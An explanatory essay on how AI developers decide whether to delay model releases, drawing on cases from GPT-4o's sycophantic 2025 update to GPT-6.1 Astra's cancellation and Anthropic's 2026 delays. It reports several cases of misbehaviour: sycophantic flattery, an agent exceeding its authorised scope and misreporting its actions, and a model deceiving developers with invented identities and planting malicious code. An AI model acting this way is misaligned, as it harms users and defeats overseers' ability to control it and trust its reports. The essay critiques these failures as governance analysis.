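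How much evidence should be needed to delay a release depends on how much harm a faulty release would do compared with a delay. Let *p* be the chance that the model has a serious fault, *H* the harm from releasing it with that fault, and *D* the harm from waiting long enough to find and fix it. Waiting is worthwhile when *pH* > *D*, or *p* > *D*/*H*. If the faulty release would do ten times as much harm as the delay, any chance of a fault above 10% justifies waiting. Requiring proof of a fault before delaying makes sense only if the delay would do almost as much harm as the faulty release.

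### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, OpenAI's staff could clearly see the problem from early use and complaints. Late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

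The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before OpenAI launched a new version of GPT-4o, the automatic tests looked good and the people in a small trial liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, but they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related problems, but its launch process included no test for it. The managers decided to launch on the basis of the good results, despite the testers' unease. OpenAI later said this was "the wrong call".

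The company then promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was indirect or came from testers' impressions. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates. It had not announced this one because it expected the change to be subtle. The promise about blocking matters most because, at least on paper, testers no longer need a measurement to stop a launch.

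### Optimism, missing measurements or commercial pressure

OpenAI's account is good evidence that measurements were missing. The user trial was arguably worse than no measurement, because it mostly recorded whether people liked the model, and people tend to like being flattered. Suppose a flattering model does well in such a trial 80% of the time and a sound one 60%. If the testers' unease had suggested a 20% chance that the model had this serious fault, the good trial result should have raised that chance to 25%, but OpenAI's managers treated the result as a reason to worry less.

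The managers had heard the warning, so a missing test doesn't fully explain that decision. They may have been optimistic and read mixed evidence to suit their plan, but they may also have had sensible reasons to discount the testers. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out fine. If the testers had objected to half of them, a vague objection would be weak evidence of a problem.

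The account mentions no deadline, rival or revenue target. That is weak evidence against commercial pressure, because a company has little reason to disclose them. Launching a product because customers like it is also arguably a commercial decision by definition. Separating bias from incentive would require the managers' private estimates from before the launch. Without them, only the lack of measurements is well established.

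### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. According to *The Deferral Trap*, a publication on how organisations govern their use of AI, the company had concluded that the model's hacking abilities made a broad release irresponsible. It instead gave selected technology partners access through Project Glasswing, so that defenders could prepare before attackers obtained a similar model.

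Anthropic launched Fable 5, a model of the same class, in June after putting filters in place. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said it had held Mythos back for four months (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). He was defending Anthropic's safety record at the time, so he had a motive to stress the sacrifice.

This was probably an easier decision than most. The finding was about what the model could do, which a company can demonstrate, and an obvious remedy was to restrict access and build better filters. Partners could also try the model themselves, so the evidence of its abilities did not come only from Anthropic.

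### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the release in late September. According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported its actions. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, Associated Press, 2026) attributed the decision to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

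The model had also become more persistent. Customers want an agent that keeps working after an error message, but one that never gives up may look for a way around a permission check. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and "avoiding laziness" (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*). Under its spring 2025 procedure, OpenAI would mainly have tracked a rise in deception. Seventeen months later, it cancelled a release because of such a rise, which suggests that the promise it made after the GPT-4o update had some effect.

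The standard was still modest, because "no worse than the last model" is a safe rule only if the last model was safe. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, points out that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, was not obviously safe either. On the day the cancellation became public, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It had invented identities to deceive developers and put malicious code into public software projects. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* had described the same model as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. The tests were different, so both results may be right.

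OpenAI said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while it worked on the faults. On 17 November it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which has a section on a test called "Blocker Deception". In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem doesn't necessarily remove the cause. He wanted evidence that an improvement holds beyond those tests.

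A model that hasn't improved can still pass if it is tested enough times. Suppose the pharmacy assistant really gets 2% of difficult questions wrong, twice the chain's limit. It still has about a 24% chance of passing a test that allows two errors in 200 questions. If the engineers make five versions, none better than the original, and test each on a fresh set of 200 questions, there is a 74% chance that at least one passes. A company that fixes and retests a model should therefore report the number of attempts and keep some tests that its engineers never see.

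### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining would start in January instead of November, or later if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no particular incident or concern prompted the delay. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy the model.

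Some news reports confused this with a separate decision about releases. In a passage quoted by CyberScoop, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. In this case, Anthropic's own finding led directly to a pause. Amodei didn't give the length of that pause in the passage, and the six weeks apply to pretraining.

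Anthropic had also limited its employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. After the hacking-test incidents it disclosed in July, it stopped the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports. These decisions matter because a model can do damage before release, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

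*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had since moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. The company will also try waiting 14 days before using a significantly stronger model to help develop the next one. Amodei thinks the law should require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

He called six weeks a substantial delay because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors didn't seem to mind. Anthropic's shares had begun trading eleven days earlier, and they rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's price is poor evidence of what a delay costs, but it counts against the assumption that investors always punish caution. Anthropic also had a reputation to repair. Earlier that month, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared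 that the company was not a safe AI lab, so the delay could have been good publicity as well as sincere.

### What outsiders can know

In each of these cases, the public knows the reasons mainly from the company. Barez noted that OpenAI hadn't explained publicly what it meant by staying within scope. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor at City St George's, University of London, agreed with the decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra but said the published information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei conceding the general point about Anthropic's long reports: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

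The known cases are also an unrepresentative sample, so nobody outside the companies can calculate how often a warning stops a launch. A company gains credit by announcing that it held a model back, but it has no reason to announce that it overruled its testers and nothing bad happened. We know about the testers' warning on GPT-4o because the update failed publicly and OpenAI chose to explain the failure.

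### What companies have promised

Many developers have said in published safety frameworks what they will do when a model becomes dangerous. Ideally a framework is a set of if-then rules. For example, if a model can help a novice make a weapon, the company doesn't release it unless its filters withstand a certain number of hours of expert attack.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could close much of the gap by adopting practices already in use.

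The weakest parts are those that matter most when a test goes badly. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Most companies said only that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate". It was often unclear who made the final decision or could veto it. Several companies measured their risks relative to competitors', which could let the whole industry lower its standards together. Most also scored near zero on looking for unknown risks, and OpenAI missed sycophancy because of this kind of gap.

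Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, which promotes better risk management, and they took their criteria from a framework some of them helped write. They also scored companies' written commitments rather than their conduct, and a company may behave well under a vague framework or ignore a precise one. The scores are therefore better evidence that outsiders can't hold companies to their promises than that the companies are reckless.

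### What the law requires

Stelling and colleagues describe the European and Californian rules. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) summarises the state laws, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) covers the Illinois audits.

| Rules | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Signatories give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria, as a way of showing that they comply with the AI Act |
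| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers. Fines for breaking one's own framework reach $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Publish a framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Duties similar to those in the other two states, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

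None of these rules requires a developer to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model. California can fine a company for breaking its own commitments, but a company can reduce that risk by committing to less. Stelling and colleagues add that it is unclear what would count as a violation. For example, a commitment that says a company "may consider pausing" would be very hard to break.

### Ways to bind the decision

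A company can set its thresholds before it sees the results. This makes it harder to decide afterwards that a bad score is acceptable, and it lets outsiders notice if the company later relaxes the thresholds. But thresholds cover only what somebody has thought to measure. They would not have stopped the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI had no test for sycophancy.

A company that sets its own danger thresholds can also remove them. Anthropic once promised to stop training models that crossed specific thresholds, but it now promises safeguards and published evaluations instead, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued. This argument has some merit, but any competing developer can make it at any time, so a promise that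 can be dropped for this reason is a weak constraint.

A less demanding option is for the developer to publish predictions before launch, stating how often it expects the model to lie about its work and what rate would make it withdraw the model. The forecast doesn't prevent a launch, but it makes it harder for the developer to redefine success later. The developer has to keep the same graders long enough to score the forecast, which OpenAI failed to do for GPT-5.5's chat forecasts.

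Outside reviewers can notice things that insiders have missed or got used to. GPT-4o's flattery became obvious within days of the launch. So a few independent testers with a week's access might well have caught it, though they would still have had to persuade OpenAI to act on it.

A right to block is the only one of these measures that works when managers are determined to launch. A company can give this right to a safety officer who must sign off on every release. Stelling and colleagues found a detailed description of an executive risk officer only in Anthropic's framework. An internal veto suits a problem like sycophancy, where the evidence is a matter of judgment and the company can act within hours. However, the chief executive can usually replace the officer.

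Several people want the government to be able to block the most dangerous models. Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision about GPT-6.1 Astra but calls it "negligent and naive" to rely on any private company to make such a decision. Companies make money from better models, and a trailing competitor may be less careful. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that includes testing, embedded evaluators and limits on the pace of development. It also proposes blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says the government should be able to block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, but warns against overly broad powers.

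A government veto would address Anthropic's worry about pausing alone, at least among companies in the same country, because they would all have to stop at the same point. But officials may lack the expertise to judge a model, or may decide for political reasons, as NIST reportedly did when it withheld its red-teaming report. Blocking a safe model would also harm people, including those who would have used it to defend their networks. These objections are much weaker for a model that could help someone start an epidemic than for one with ordinary faults, which a company can correct after launch.

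### The dismissals at OpenAI

These arrangements all depend on staff being willing to report bad news. On 9 October 2026, eleven days after news of the GPT-6.1 cancellation broke, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press (2026) reported both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

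OpenAI said the three researchers had committed a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but he said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

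The public statements don't settle who is right. A company that gives outsiders deep access needs rules about what its staff may tell them, and employees can break such rules with good intentions. But the dismissals could discourage dissent even if OpenAI's account is accurate. An employee who has only an impression that a model is slightly off will weigh sharing it against the risk of getting into trouble. Colleagues who aren't sure what the three did wrong may tell evaluators less than the rules allow.

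A company can reduce this effect by writing down what staff may share with an evaluator without asking permission, and by letting evaluators interview staff in private. California's whistleblower protections may help with serious dangers, but they are unlikely to matter to a tester whose only concern is a model's tone.

### Releasing gradually and learning from use

OpenAI also learned from the GPT-4o update that its evaluations would never catch everything and that real use helps it spot subtle problems. This is the main argument for releasing a model gradually. Developers can give it to a few people, watch what happens, and widen access if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI planned to offer GPT-6 Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a group of testers first, and Project Glasswing took a similar approach. Waiting for certainty would also deprive people of a useful product, possibly forever,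 since no amount of testing proves that a model is safe.

Releasing a model to a small share of traffic first can expose common failures while few people are affected. Suppose a product will have ten million conversations a day, and the developer starts with 1% of them for a week, or 700,000 conversations. A failure that happens once in 100,000 conversations will occur about seven times in that week. If the developer notices and fixes it before the full release, about seven people will have encountered it, compared with about 100 a day if the product had been fully released at the start.

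The same trial is nearly useless for rare failures, because a week at 1% is too small a sample to reveal them. A gradual release also misses harm that builds up slowly, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, and harm that the developer isn't measuring. OpenAI tried the GPT-4o update on a small group first, and the group liked it. Trusted partners are an even less representative sample when the danger comes from criminals, because the developer has deliberately kept criminals out.

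Critics can also object that the people affected by failures in the trial didn't agree to be test subjects. Using volunteers, as in OpenAI's proposed early trials, would partly address this, but an agent might still harm third parties who hadn't agreed to take part.

Whether gradual release is reasonable depends mostly on whether the developer can undo the damage. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in about a day, but it couldn't undo a rash decision someone had already made on the updated model's advice. Nor could it have recalled instructions for a weapon or a copy of the model's weights. When harm can't be undone, the developer has to make the case that the model is safe before giving any outsider access, and a first week without incidents should do little to reassure anyone.
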